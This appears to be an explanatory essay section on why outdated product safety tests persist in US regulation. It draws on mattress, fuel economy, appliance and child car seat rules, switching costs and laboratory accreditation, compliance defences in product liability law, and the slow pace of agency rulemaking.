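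The test is still in force in late 2026. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) did not include the 2005 proceeding in its list of long-unfinished rulemakings that the agency dropped in August 2025, though the list was not exhaustive. In June 2026 the agency proposed to renew the record-keeping requirements for both mattress standards, according to ISPA's *CPSC Publishes Information Request For Mattress Flammability Standards* (2026). Its existing approval to collect the records was due to expire on 31 October.

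### When the old results have drifted

The CPSC has been considering changes to a smaller test in the same regulation since at least 2023, according to ISPA's *CPSC Announces Meeting and Requests Comments on Mattress Flammability Standards* (2023). Makers often change only a mattress's ticking. Instead of burning another whole mattress, they can stretch the new fabric over a wooden box padded with cotton batting and place lit cigarettes on it. The result puts the fabric in a class, and a maker can, for example, replace one Class B fabric with another.

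In November 2024, ISPA (2024) complained to the CPSC that suitable batting had become hard to buy. Most commercial batting now contains some boric acid, which makes cotton burn less readily and can produce wrong results. The cotton had changed under the same regulatory text, just as the Pall Malls had varied for years under an unchanged description. Keeping a test's wording the same therefore does not guarantee that this year's results are comparable with those from twenty years ago.

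ISPA suggested replacing the box and batting with a surface that cannot burn, such as a metal grill, or replacing the cigarette with an electric heater for this test only. But it wanted any new method's results to correlate with the old one's, and it asked that a fabric in Class B under the current test stay in Class B under a modified one. It called this neutrality, meaning above all that the standards should not become harder to meet. If contaminated batting has put some fabrics in the wrong class, a new test that kept every fabric in its current class would preserve those errors.

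### Comparability that Congress requires

Congress has sometimes written comparability into a statute. Two good examples concern energy use, and neither is a safety test.

Federal law has required carmakers to meet a minimum average fuel economy since the late 1970s. For passenger cars, section 32904(c) of title 49 of the United States Code requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to measure fuel economy with the procedures it used for model year 1975, or with procedures that give comparable results. The 1975 procedures combine a simulated city drive, weighted at 55%, with a simulated highway drive, weighted at 45%. Neither goes faster than about 60 miles an hour, and technicians run both with the air conditioning off.

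The requirement does not apply to the mileage labels on new cars, so the EPA was free to adopt more realistic methods for them, which it did from model year 2008. A car's label now usually shows a lower figure than the one that counts towards its maker's average.

The 1975 scale protects carmakers from a hidden tightening of the law. If the EPA adopted a harder test that cut every result by 20%, a firm could fall below the required average without changing its cars. But Congress could have prevented this by telling regulators to lower the required average to match the new test.

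Under section 6293(e) of title 42 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Energy must work out whether a new test for household appliances would change their measured energy use. If it would, the Secretary must reset the energy limit in the same rulemaking. The Department of Energy tests a representative sample of products that only just meet the old limit, and their average on the new test becomes the new limit. Models that complied before the change still count as complying.

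Suppose that refrigerators of a certain size may use at most 400 kilowatt-hours a year. Five models use exactly that much on the old test, and 430, 440, 450, 460 and 470 on a new test in which technicians open the doors more often. The new limit is the average, 450. Two of the five models now exceed it, but their makers can keep selling them because the models met the old limit.

This arrangement fully protects existing approvals and keeps the limit about as strict as before, while still allowing the test to improve. The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Test procedures*, also requires the department to review each test at least every seven years. Raw measurements from before and after a test change are not directly comparable, but the sample gives a rough conversion from the old scale to the new.

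A safety agency could not copy the method so easily. Both refrigerator tests measure electricity use, so the products that just pass the old one are a reasonable guide to where the new limit should go. Under a safety rule, the products that just pass the old test may be the ones that injure people. A new limit set at their average would keep roughly half of them legal, and the exemption for existing models would cover the rest.

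### Comparing two tests product by product

A crosswalk is a study or formula that translates results on an old test into results on a new one. In the simplest kind, researchers run both tests on the same products and count the passes and failures. Here is an invented crosswalk for 200 products.

| | Pass new test | Fail new test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass old test | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Fail old test | 10 | 10 | 20 |
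| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The pass rate falls only from 90% to 85%, but 20 products lose their approval and 10 gain it, so the tests give different results for 30 of the 200. The makers of the 20 have a strong reason to oppose the new test, while the makers of the 10 have less reason to campaign for it, since they may have redesigned or abandoned their products long ago.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. A product close to the pass mark can pass one run of a test and fail the next, so the agency should also run the old test twice. If 12 products change verdict between the two runs, many of the 30 disagreements are probably not caused by the new method.

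Moving the pass mark will not remove the remaining disagreements between the two tests. Suppose the agency relaxes the new test until 180 products pass, the same number as before. Even if all ten extra products come from the 20 that had lost approval, the other ten still lose it, and the ten that gained approval keep it. To protect every old approval, the agency would have to keep relaxing the mark until the worst of the 180 originally approved products passed, and by then the new test might reject almost nothing.

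Two tests that measure different properties will disagree about some products unless the properties go together in every product. For example, polyester tends to melt under a cigarette instead of smouldering, so it does well in the cigarette test, but it can still burn in an open flame. ISPA's letter describes mattresses that failed the open-flame test after the maker had correctly replaced one Class B ticking with another. If a new test agreed with the old one about every product, it would add no information about which products to allow.

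In the invented heater example, the reason to adopt a carpet test is that it would take approval away from the six models that set carpet alight. An agency that insisted on the same verdicts as before would have to reject the test for doing this. It would do better to compare the injury records of the products whose approval status changes. If the 20 that lose approval have hurt sixty people and the 10 that gain it have hurt one, the new test is very likely better. If injuries are spread evenly, switching tests would cause manufacturers a lot of trouble without making products safer.

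It is easier to spare makers from retesting and to keep a statistical series going. An agency can exempt existing designs for a few years, though this leaves some doubtful products on sale. It can also run both tests side by side and use the overlap to join the two series, much as the CPSC calculated its fire deaths both ways. This requires a supply of the old test materials and specimens of the old products. Old AI models may be easier to keep than old mattresses. NIST began too late to make such a comparison for the 1972 test, since the oldest Pall Malls it measured dated from 1992.

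## Laboratories, equipment and the cost of changing a test

A laboratory that has spent half a million dollars on a test rig will probably not welcome a new test that makes the rig useless. Switching costs are a good reason to keep an old test, but sunk costs and vested interests are not. People often confuse all three when they explain the survival of old tests by an industry's "sunk costs in test facilities".

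A sunk cost is money that someone has already spent and cannot recover. A switching cost arises only if the test changes. A vested interest is a gain that some people make from keeping the test, usually at other people's expense.

Suppose a laboratory paid $500,000 two years ago for a rig that will last ten years. A better test needs a different rig that costs $100,000. The laboratory also earns $80,000 a year from the old test, partly because no competitor nearby can run it. The $500,000 is gone whichever test the law requires. The $100,000 is a switching cost, and a regulator should weigh it against the injuries the better test would prevent. The $80,000 is a vested interest, and most of it is not a cost to society, because if a competitor buys the new rig and takes the work, the competitor gains the money the laboratory loses.

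Replacing the old rig costs the laboratory $100,000, the price of the new one. Adding the old rig's remaining value, $400,000 in the laboratory's accounts, would count the same loss twice, because the laboratory loses the ability to do the job and the new rig restores it.

People who use the usual phrase to explain why a laboratory opposes a new test generally mean a vested interest, because the laboratory is defending the income that the rig still brings in. Anyone who uses it as a reason for keeping the test must mean a switching cost, and should be able to say how large that cost is.

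### How accreditation ties laboratories to a method

Makers of most children's products in the United States must have them tested by an accredited outside laboratory before certifying them. If the CPSC has specified a test, section 1112.21 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the laboratory to use it. A laboratory that invents a better crib test can still run it, but the crib's maker cannot base the certificate on the result.

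OSHA's system is similar. Several workplace rules require employers to use equipment that a "Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory" has tested or approved (OSHA 2024). OSHA recognises each laboratory for a particular list of test standards, called its scope. There were 19 of these laboratories in January 2020, according to *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) by Intertek, which is one of them. The scope also depends on which of a laboratory's sites OSHA has approved, and OSHA renews the recognition every five years.

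These arrangements protect buyers from incompetent laboratories, but they probably make it harder to find out whether a new test is better. Few makers will pay for a test that cannot support a certificate, so laboratories have little reason to buy the equipment. Without it, nobody produces the results that would show how well the new test predicts injuries. A regulator that wants this evidence often has to pay for the testing.

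Accreditation can be flexible. OSHA can change its list of test standards by publishing a notice, as it did in *Modification to the List of Appropriate NRTL Program Test Standards* (2023), which also adjusted the scopes of several laboratories. Gaulin's *OSHA Deletes 16 Recognized Test Standards from the NRTL Program* describes a similar notice that removed standards their publishers had withdrawn. This process removes abandoned tests, but not poor tests that their publishers still support.

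The programme grew out of a dispute between organisations with a financial stake in testing. OSHA's rules once required or implied that only UL and Factory Mutual, an insurers' testing organisation, could certify products. According to OSHA, other laboratories claimed that this was costing them money and pressed for the change that allowed them to certify products too. The dispute was about who could run the tests, and the tests stayed much the same.

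For manufacturers, the cost of testing can matter more than the price of any equipment. In the May 2021 *Section 610 Rule Review of 16 CFR Part 1107*, CPSC staff concluded that outside testing was still a significant cost for some small businesses, which have fewer sales over which to spread it. As with the mattress cigarette, the CPSC waives retesting if a revised test is functionally equivalent to the old one, but not if the new test measures something different.

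### A car seat from 1974

The US test for children's car seats shows how large these costs can be. Under NHTSA's Standard 213, a technician straps the child seat to a padded bench on a sled and puts a child-sized dummy in it. The sled then changes speed by 30 miles an hour, as in a severe frontal crash. The child seat must stay in one piece, keep the forces on the head and chest below set limits, and stop the dummy's head from moving too far forward.

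The bench is supposed to represent the back seat of a car. NHTSA originally modelled it on the front seat of a 1974 Chevrolet Impala and revised it in 2003, but cars had since changed. In 2012 Congress told NHTSA to make the bench resemble "a single representative motor vehicle rear seat" and to finish the rule within four years.

NHTSA's researchers measured 43 rear seating positions in 24 vehicles from model year 2010. The seat cushions were about 90 mm thick on average, while the cushion on the test bench was 152 mm. The old test also secured most child seats with a lap belt, although lap-and-shoulder belts had become normal in back seats. The new bench has a thinner, stiffer cushion, a taller back and a lap-and-shoulder belt, but keeps the same seat and back angles.

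NHTSA's final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), puts the price of the new bench at $9,300, about as much as two sled runs at roughly $4,600 each. If each of the 38 child seat makers the agency counted bought one, the industry would spend $353,400. Makers do not have to buy the bench because, unlike crib makers, they certify their own products and need only take due care. In practice, though, they copy NHTSA's test, and most hire commercial laboratories to run it.

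Running the tests costs far more than the bench does. Two safety groups, SafetyBeltSafe and Safe Ride News, asked NHTSA to keep testing child seats with a lap belt as well, for families with older cars. NHTSA agreed to do so until September 2029 and estimated the cost at $5,198,000 a year, or 1,130 runs at $4,600 each. The estimated yearly cost of keeping this one part of the old procedure alongside the new one was nearly fifteen times the price of 38 benches. The Juvenile Products Manufacturers Association (JPMA), a trade body, petitioned against the requirement, and NHTSA (2024) removed it.

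The new bench has not kept many products off the market. Nearly all the child seats that NHTSA tested on it passed. Four models let the dummy's head travel too far, and in preliminary runs some booster seats came close to or exceeded the limits for head and chest forces. NHTSA said it lacked the data to estimate how many injuries the new bench would prevent.

This makes it hard to say whether the old bench was entrenched. It was certainly out of date, and a test that resembles modern cars ought to better predict what happens in them. But if almost the same seats pass on both benches, most of the benefit will come from future designs, which makers will now develop on a cushion and belt like those in real cars.

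### What the makers and laboratories wanted

Everyone who commented on the question supported a new bench. They argued about whether different laboratories would get the same results from it.

Graco, a large maker of child seats, cited tests of one of its boosters. The average chest acceleration was 51.5 g at Calspan, a commercial laboratory, and 58.8 g at NHTSA's research centre. The legal limit is 60 g. Graco calculated that with this much variation about one seat in ten would fail.

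NHTSA disagreed. It had paid for trials at three laboratories, two of which built the bench from its drawings, and most results had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average) below 10%. NHTSA treated anything below 10% as good, which is reasonable for judging a test method but less reassuring to a manufacturer. A seat that averages 55 g with a coefficient of variation of 10% will exceed the 60 g limit in nearly one run in five. Graco's complaint was therefore fair for seats close to the limit, although most of the chest results in NHTSA's trials varied by much less than 10%.

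JPMA asked for tighter control of the foam. It had tested cushions between 93 and 112 mm thick, all within the proposed tolerance, and found that thickness affected some readings. NHTSA cut the tolerance for the seat cushion from half an inch either way to a quarter. JPMA also suggested that the industry pay for a mould so that every laboratory could use identical blocks. NHTSA was interested but cautious, because it did not want the test to depend on a single source. The CPSC's experience with its cigarette suggests that NHTSA's caution was wise.

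NHTSA gave child seat makers three years to prepare, about as long as a typical design cycle. A standard must normally take effect within a year of issue, but the law allows longer for good cause. A long lead time lowers the switching cost, because makers can adapt a seat when they would be redesigning it anyway, but it also means that children ride longer in seats designed to the old test.

The agency issued the rule in December 2023 and made the new bench compulsory for seats manufactured from 5 December 2026. It has not changed that date. News reports of a delay refer to a separate side-impact test, Standard 213a, which simulates a car door being pushed in towards the child and was due to become compulsory on 30 June 2025.

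In November 2024 eight firms, including Diono and Peg Perego, asked for more time to comply. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 213a; Child Restraint Systems* (2025), they warned of a shortage of child seats and cited "limited availability of compliance lab sled time". NHTSA proposed moving the date to 5 December 2026, to match the date for the bench rule. During the earlier rulemaking, NHTSA had refused Graco's request that the two rules start together.

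Both requirements are now in force. ABC News' *Updated federal car seat safety requirements go into effect* (2026) reports that the extension was meant to help smaller manufacturers and that, according to NHTSA, most large ones had already met the new standards. Firms that had prepared in time could not recover what they had spent, but they may still have had a vested interest in the original date, because enforcing it would have taken some competitors' products off the shelves.

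The shortage of sled time was a switching cost beyond the price of the equipment. A laboratory is unlikely to build another sled for a rush that will last a year or two, so some makers have to wait if all of them must certify their product ranges at once. Because the side-impact test was an addition, the delay did not keep an older test in force, but a replacement test could cause the same kind of queue.

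The laboratories had less reason than the makers to resist, because they sell tests and a new test means that makers have to buy more of them. Calspan, one of the three laboratories that had run NHTSA's trials, warned makers on its website that seats that complied might fail on the new bench, and offered to help. A laboratory may oppose a change that favours a competitor's equipment, but laboratories as a group benefit from some change.

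### When each firm waits for the other

Economists have a different explanation of why an industry might keep an inferior standard. Each firm may be afraid to switch alone, even if every firm would be happy to pay the cost of switching. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked when this fear can keep an industry from switching.

In a hypothetical example, two firms use an old standard, and their products have to work together. The table shows invented payoffs to one firm for each combination of the two firms' choices.

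| | Other firm uses old standard | Other firm uses new standard |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses old standard | 10 | 5 |
| This firm uses new standard | 6 | 12 |

Both firms would be better off on the new standard, with 12 each instead of 10. If each knows the other's payoffs, they will switch. Once one has moved, the other will follow, because it gets 12 by following and 5 by staying behind. The first firm knows this in advance, so it can move safely. Farrell and Saloner showed that an industry cannot get trapped on a worse standard when firms have full information and the same preferences.

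Now suppose that neither firm knows whether the other wants to switch. There is an even chance that the other firm is reluctant and would stay on the old standard even if left alone there. A firm that moves first then gets 12 if the other is keen and 6 if it is reluctant, an average of 9. By waiting, it gets at least 10. So both firms wait, even if both are keen and would each have got 12 by switching. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess inertia".

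In this example the firms could solve the problem by talking, because neither would gain by lying. If the reluctant firm pretended to be keen, it would end up alone on the old standard with a payoff of 5. Talking helps less when the firms want different things.

Spulber, an economist who shares Liebowitz and Margolis's doubts about lock-in, argues that it is rare because people find ways to coordinate. Whichever side is right about markets, a regulator can make everyone switch at once. The economist Rysman makes a similar point: when consumers hold back because two standards are competing, a social planner can end the delay by eliminating one of them. NHTSA did much the same by setting an end date for the old bench, so no child-seat maker had to wonder whether the others would switch.

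Fear of changing alone therefore cannot explain why a test survives once the law requires it. That fear may still matter where nobody can order everyone to change, for example when several countries each wait for the others.

Switching costs can still keep a codified test in place, but only by influencing the regulator. Firms know what a change would cost them and the regulator mostly does not, so it has to rely on their comments. A firm that expects its products to fail the new test has reason to exaggerate the cost, and one that expects to pass may not bother to comment.

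Cost-benefit analysis can further discourage changing a test. NHTSA could estimate the cost of its bench to the nearest hundred dollars but could not quantify the injuries it would prevent. This hardly mattered because the change cost a few hundred thousand dollars and Congress had ordered it. An agency that proposed a $50 million change on its own initiative, with no estimate of the benefits, would find it much harder to defend, even if the new test were clearly better engineering.

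The child-seat bench is an exception to this pattern. It was cheap and the makers supported it, but NHTSA issued the final rule more than seven years after Congress's July 2016 deadline.

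## What passing a test is worth in court

A maker might prefer an old test because passing it can help in court, as well as to avoid the price of equipment and retesting. If someone injured by a product sues, the maker can point out that the product passed the test the law required. Depending on the product and the place, this may make no difference, help a little or end the case. Lawyers call a rule a safe harbour if it shields a maker from some or all liability because the product met a stated requirement.

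### From no protection to immunity

Suppose that a portable heater passes the official test, tips over in someone's living room and burns the house down.

Passing a test sometimes does not help the defendant. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Product liability action; admissible evidence*, a court may not admit evidence that a product met a standard unrelated to the injury, so a heater's success in an electric shock test would not help after a fire. In Texas, meeting even a relevant standard is no defence for asbestos work. Under Counsel Stack's *Compliance with Standards Not a Defense to Civil Liability* (2026), a contractor who met the state's minimum standards can still lose the lawsuit.

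More often, passing counts as evidence that the maker took care. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out the usual rule in its Restatements, summaries of American case law that courts often follow. Under section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a jury may find a compliant defendant negligent "where a reasonable man would take additional precautions". Under section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), courts should consider compliance when deciding whether a product is defective, but it does not settle the question. Breaking a safety rule, however, normally does prove negligence.

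Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, defends this apparent double standard by comparing costs with risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator considered only electric shocks and required a $2 part that prevents $3 worth of shocks per heater. A $6 switch would prevent those shocks and $5 worth of fires. Because the switch prevents $8 of harm for $6, a jury can reasonably call a heater without it defective. That verdict does not contradict the regulator, who never considered fires. If the regulator had weighed both dangers and rejected the switch, Geistfeld thinks the court should accept that decision and treat compliance as a complete defence.

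Some states give compliance more weight by statute. Colorado courts presume that a product was not defective if it met the applicable government standards when the maker sold it, according to Justia's text of the statute (2024). The injured person can rebut this presumption by proving otherwise. In FindLaw's copy of the same section, courts also presume that a product was defective if it broke a government standard. Michigan has a presumption in favour of makers who comply, but none against those who don't.

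Utah's presumption is weak because the injured person has to prove the same thing with or without it, so it does little more than show the jury that compliance matters. The Texas presumption is much stronger, as a seat belt case showed.

In November 2015 Sarah Milburn, who was 23, took an Uber in Dallas and sat in the middle of the third row of a Honda Odyssey. The belt for that seat comes down from the ceiling, and its lower end unhooks so that the seat can fold into the floor. The lower end was unhooked that night, so when Milburn buckled the belt across her chest, her lap was unrestrained. A pickup truck hit the van and overturned it, and the belt caught her neck and left her quadriplegic. Her lawyers later asked 53 people to fasten the same belt with the lower end unhooked, and 50 fastened it incorrectly.

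A federal standard expressly allows this kind of belt in folding seats, so under the 2003 Texas statute Honda was presumed not liable unless Milburn could show that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that Honda had withheld or misrepresented relevant information. The jury found the standard inadequate, and the trial court awarded just under $26 million.

The Texas Supreme Court reversed the award in June 2024 in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*. Justice Lehrmann wrote for seven of the nine justices that proving a design dangerous does not by itself prove the standard inadequate. Milburn's experts also had to address NHTSA's reasons for allowing the belt, and they had not. The agency had weighed the risk of misuse against the cost of other belts and the loss of cargo space. Justice Devine dissented. He regarded federal standards as a "bare minimum" and thought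 the majority had made a rebuttable presumption practically conclusive. Justice Blacklock, who joined the majority, agreed with Devine that juries should decide whether a standard was adequate, so the presumption may be weaker in later cases.

Federal law can also override a state's injury law altogether, which lawyers call preemption. In the U.S. Code's vehicle safety provisions, the section *Relationship to other laws* bars states from setting their own standard on a subject that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. But under the section's savings clause, which preserves other legal rights, complying with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the law that judges develop case by case. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, because a verdict that a car needed an airbag has much the same effect as a state rule requiring airbags.

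The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). The car, a 1987 model without an airbag, complied with the federal standard of the time, which let makers choose among several automatic restraints and phased them in gradually. The Court held, five to four, that federal law barred the claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, despite the savings clause, because the government had deliberately sought a mix of devices and a legal duty to fit airbags would have frustrated that plan.

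The Court ruled the other way on seat belts in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Makers had been free to fit either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in some rear seats, and the family of a woman who died wearing a lap belt sued. The Court let the claim go ahead because the government had allowed lap belts mainly to limit costs and had no policy of preserving the choice. Preemption in car cases thus depends on why the regulator wrote the rule, and passing the test is not enough. Safety Research & Strategies' *Midnight Regulation Provokes Controversy* reports that when NHTSA asserted preemption in a later seating rule, the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the agency was applying *Geier* to completely different facts.

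Complete immunity is rarer. From 1996, Michigan gave it to makers of FDA-approved drugs, provided that the FDA had not withdrawn the approval, the maker had not obtained it by bribery or deception, and the drug and its label matched what the FDA had approved (MichiganVotes, *2023 Senate Bill 410 / Public Act 285*, 2023). The law led to the mass dismissal of hundreds of claims, according to the law firm Tucker Ellis's *Michigan Product Liability Law* (2024). A 2023 act ended the immunity (MichiganVotes, 2023), and since February 2024 drug makers have had only the rebuttable presumption that other Michigan manufacturers get (Drug & Device Law Blog, 2024).

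### Compliance under the EU's new directive

Compliance helps European makers much less in court. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, which the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed in May. Products now include software, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

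Courts must consider safety requirements along with all other circumstances. If a product fails a mandatory requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that it was defective. Meeting the requirement creates no presumption in the maker's favour. National governments generally may not adopt rules more lenient than the directive's, so a European country probably could not copy the Texas statute.

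Complying with a rule is a complete defence only if the compliance caused the defect. Under the invented heater rule with the steel plate, a maker whose heater passes the test and then sets fire to a carpet cannot use this defence, because no law obliged the maker to sell a heater that ignites carpet. The defence would work if the law had required a particular coating and that coating turned out to be poisonous.

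Makers also escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The directive refers to the "objective" state of knowledge, so a firm is not excused because it had not read the research. Once a laboratory has published a study of approved heaters igniting carpet, this defence is unlikely to protect the makers of heaters sold afterwards, even if the regulator keeps the steel plate. European makers therefore have a reason to follow better tests before the law adopts them.

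### Whether a better test exposes old products

According to one argument, safe harbours entrench tests because legal protection depends on passing the codified test. A better test would reveal dangers in products that had passed the old one and expose their makers to claims, so makers would resist it. In the meantime, they would have less reason to build anything safer than the old test requires.

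Makers value the protection. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, which supported Honda and urged the Texas court to make the presumption hard to rebut. But the protection covers only the danger that the rule addresses. In 2014 the same court refused Kia the presumption after an airbag failed to inflate, because the federal crash test measures how well airbags work when they do inflate. Makers also keep the protection if the regulator adopts a better test, except for designs that cannot pass it.

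Replacing a test also does little to expose makers to liability for products they have already sold. The Texas, Michigan and Colorado presumptions all depend on the rules in force when the maker built or sold the product. Honda won *Geier* after Congress had required airbags in all new cars. Several laws limit how an injured person can use later improvements in court. In Michigan, if a technique came into use only after the injury, a plaintiff can generally cite it only to prove that a precaution was feasible. Colorado's law originally barred evidence of later advances in a product for any purpose, according to *The Colorado Product Liability Act of 1977*. Under the EU directive, a product is not defective just because a better one comes out later.

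New evidence threatens makers more than a new rule does. Lehrmann left open the possibility that new technology or studies could show that a standard was already inadequate when the maker built the product. Suppose the government laboratory in the heater example published its carpet fire results in 2011. A heater made in 2010 would keep its presumption, while one made in 2012 might lose it, even if the regulator had done nothing.

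After that, a regulator could restore the makers' protection by adopting the carpet test, at least for heaters that pass it. It could also study the carpet fires and publish good reasons for keeping the steel plate, which makers of the six dangerous models would much prefer. Delay would help them less, because a regulator that never considered the evidence would have made no reasoned decision for them to rely on. So the Texas law gives makers a motive to dispute the study and ask the regulator to reject it officially, but little motive to keep the regulator from looking at it.

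### The Hogan petition

In December 1998 a petitioner named Hogan asked NHTSA to "suspend" Standard 207, which sets the minimum strength of car seats, until the agency could improve it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Seating Systems* (2024) reports that Hogan objected to defendants citing compliance with the standard to justify the seats they were selling. NHTSA granted the petition, which committed it only to considering a change, and closed the rulemaking in 2004 without amending the test.

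Hogan presumably thought that a weak standard did injured people more harm than no standard. Suspending Standard 207 might have made little difference to the strength of seat backs, because the separate rule on head restraints already required about one and a half times as much strength. But Standard 207 also covers how firmly a seat is fixed to the car, and a suspension would have removed that requirement too.

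The petition is evidence that compliance mattered in court, but not that carmakers defended the standard for that reason. Most of the carmakers that had commented on earlier proposals for stronger seats opposed them, arguing from crash data that there was no safety need. Mercedes-Benz supported an upgrade, although it was subject to the same liability law. It had already designed its seats to limit the danger of their backs collapsing, so a stricter test would have cost its competitors more.

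### Whether protected makers do only the minimum

Suppose a maker expects to sell 100,000 heaters, and they will cause carpet fires that do $2 million in damage. A better switch would prevent all the fires and cost $6 per heater, or $600,000 in total. The shares in the table are invented.

| What passing the test is worth | Share of the harm the maker expects to pay for | Expected payments | Is the switch cheaper? |
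|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | 50% | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| Rebuttable presumption | 20% | $400,000 | No |
| Preemption or immunity | 0% | $0 | No |

The switch is worth fitting in every row, because it prevents $2 million of harm for $600,000. But the first row is the only one where the maker saves money by fitting it.

But most American makers sell the same model nationwide, and most states treat compliance only as evidence. If a fifth of the heaters go to states with a presumption, the maker expects to pay $880,000, so the switch still pays for itself. A presumption in a few states would probably affect who gets compensation more than how firms design products.

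For the same reason, it is hard to measure how compliance defences affect safety. Drivers in Texas mostly buy the same cars as drivers in states without a presumption, so differences in injury rates reveal little about how the law affects design. Michigan's repeal of its drug immunity is also hard to study, since patients there take the same drugs as everyone else. A nationwide change in liability would be easier to study if the safety rules did not change at the same time.

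Car seats show that makers do not always build only to the pass mark. Standard 207 requires a seat back to withstand a turning force of 373 newton-metres. In 1976 the researcher Derwyn Severy reported that seats from cars of many makes and ages substantially exceeded the requirement, and later tests by NHTSA found strengths well above 654 newton-metres. But Severy also found that the seats gave way too much in anything but a light impact, so the pass mark may have been too low to influence design.

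The Odyssey belt fits the idea better. Honda had not studied whether passengers could fasten it. Its representative testified that the design had already been on the market for almost ten years, an explanation unrelated to legal protection. Still, the Texas statute may discourage such studies, because a maker can lose the presumption by withholding relevant information from the regulator, and a maker that never ran a study has no results to withhold.

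People who favour stronger compliance defences worry about the opposite error, where a jury blames a maker for a sensible decision. If the switch cost $30 per heater, it would cost $3 million in total and prevent $2 million of harm, but a jury that sees one burned house might still blame the maker for leaving it out. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute argued for wider use of the defence, partly because regulators have expertise and can consider the whole market. Opponents such as Robert Rabin reply that the regulatory process has serious flaws. The case for the defence is weakest when a test is entrenched, because the regulator knows of a better test and has not adopted it.

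### Old tests without full protection

Car law is the main evidence against the view that old tests stay in force because they protect manufacturers from liability. The savings clause has been in the vehicle safety act since 1966, so Congress has never let carmakers treat compliance as a complete defence. Yet the seat strength test that NHTSA issued in 1967 was still in force in July 2024, when the agency asked for comments on replacing it.

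Carmakers do have some protection. Juries can take compliance into account, Lehrmann lists ten states besides Texas that have a presumption, and preemption occasionally blocks a claim. But Texas enacted its presumption only in 2003, when the seat test was already 36 years old. The savings clause also covers child seats, and their makers supported NHTSA's new test bench. The federal liability rule is the same for both products, so it cannot explain why NHTSA replaced the bench for child seats but kept the strength test for car seats.

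## How slowly safety rules are amended

NHTSA took eleven years to adopt the new test bench for child seats, although Congress had ordered the change and manufacturers supported it. The agency first proposed replacing its strength test for vehicle seats in 1974, but the old test is still in force.

Delays are easy to observe because agencies date everything they publish, but it is harder to tell whether the procedure caused a delay or the agency was busy with other work.

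### From idea to legal duty

Soodoo, a former NHTSA division chief, describes the steps in *A Primer on the NHTSA Rulemaking Process*. An amendment can begin with an order from Congress, a petition from the public or industry, or the agency's own plans. Staff then use police crash reports to estimate how much harm the change could prevent. Engineers develop the test, decide what to measure and set a pass mark.

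Federal law requires vehicle standards to be practicable, to meet a need for safety and to be "stated in objective terms". The last requirement is difficult for new tests to meet. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back NHTSA's rule on automatic crash protection because the agency had not specified the crash dummy precisely enough. In 2015 NHTSA proposed a test of how easily parents can attach a child seat to a car. To answer comments on the proposal, it had to research whether the test gave consistent results. It was still planning the final rule at the end of 2024.

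The agency then estimates the rule's costs and benefits. If the rule is "significant", for example because it would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews it before the public sees it and again before the final version is issued.

The agency then publishes its proposal and usually allows 60 or 90 days for comment. If it decides from the comments that the proposal was too strict, it can relax the final rule straight away, but if it decides the proposal was too lax, it has to publish a new one and take comments again. It is therefore easier to lower a pass mark between proposal and final rule than to raise it. An agency that doesn't yet know enough to propose anything can publish an advance notice, which consists mostly of questions.

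After NHTSA publishes a final rule, anyone has 45 days to petition the agency to reconsider, and opponents can sue. But lawsuits sometimes force a change. According to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a survey by the law firm Covington, NHTSA revised its seat belt anchorage test in September 2024 because of a court ruling against it.

### How long it takes

Soodoo puts the average time for a NHTSA rule of medium complexity at about five years. Laws passed in 2012 and 2015 ordered NHTSA to carry out 22 substantial rulemakings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Traffic Safety* (2022) that by April 2022 NHTSA had finished six, proposed seven, started another six and not begun three. All six finished rules missed their deadlines, one by nearly six years.

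Other agencies can be slower. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), GAO found that the standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years.

NHTSA's own count looks better than GAO's. Its *Rulemaking Status Report* lists 38 of 57 mandates, including those from a third law passed in 2021, as complete in December 2024. But GAO left out minor rulemakings, so the two counts are not comparable. NHTSA also counted a mandate on seat strength as complete because Congress had ordered only an advance notice.

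Here are four changes to vehicle rules, with the time each has taken.

| Change | Start | Final rule | Makers must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bench for child seats | 2012, order from Congress | December 2023 | December 2026 |
| Rear seat belt reminders | 2012, order from Congress | Early 2025 | September 2028 |
| New tests for heavy-vehicle tyres | 2010, proposal | None by December 2024 | No date |
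| Deletion of an expired clause on school buses | May 2025, proposal | June 2026 | July 2026 |

The last row is a useful baseline. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 207; Seating Systems* (2026) removed a clause about buses built before October 2011. Although nobody commented on the proposal, it took a year and four days to become final. The agency had to address about a dozen statutes and executive orders and certify, among other things, that the deletion would not affect relations with Indian tribes. A year is a long time for so small a change, but it is far short of eleven years, so most of the delay in the harder cases must come from something other than these routine requirements.

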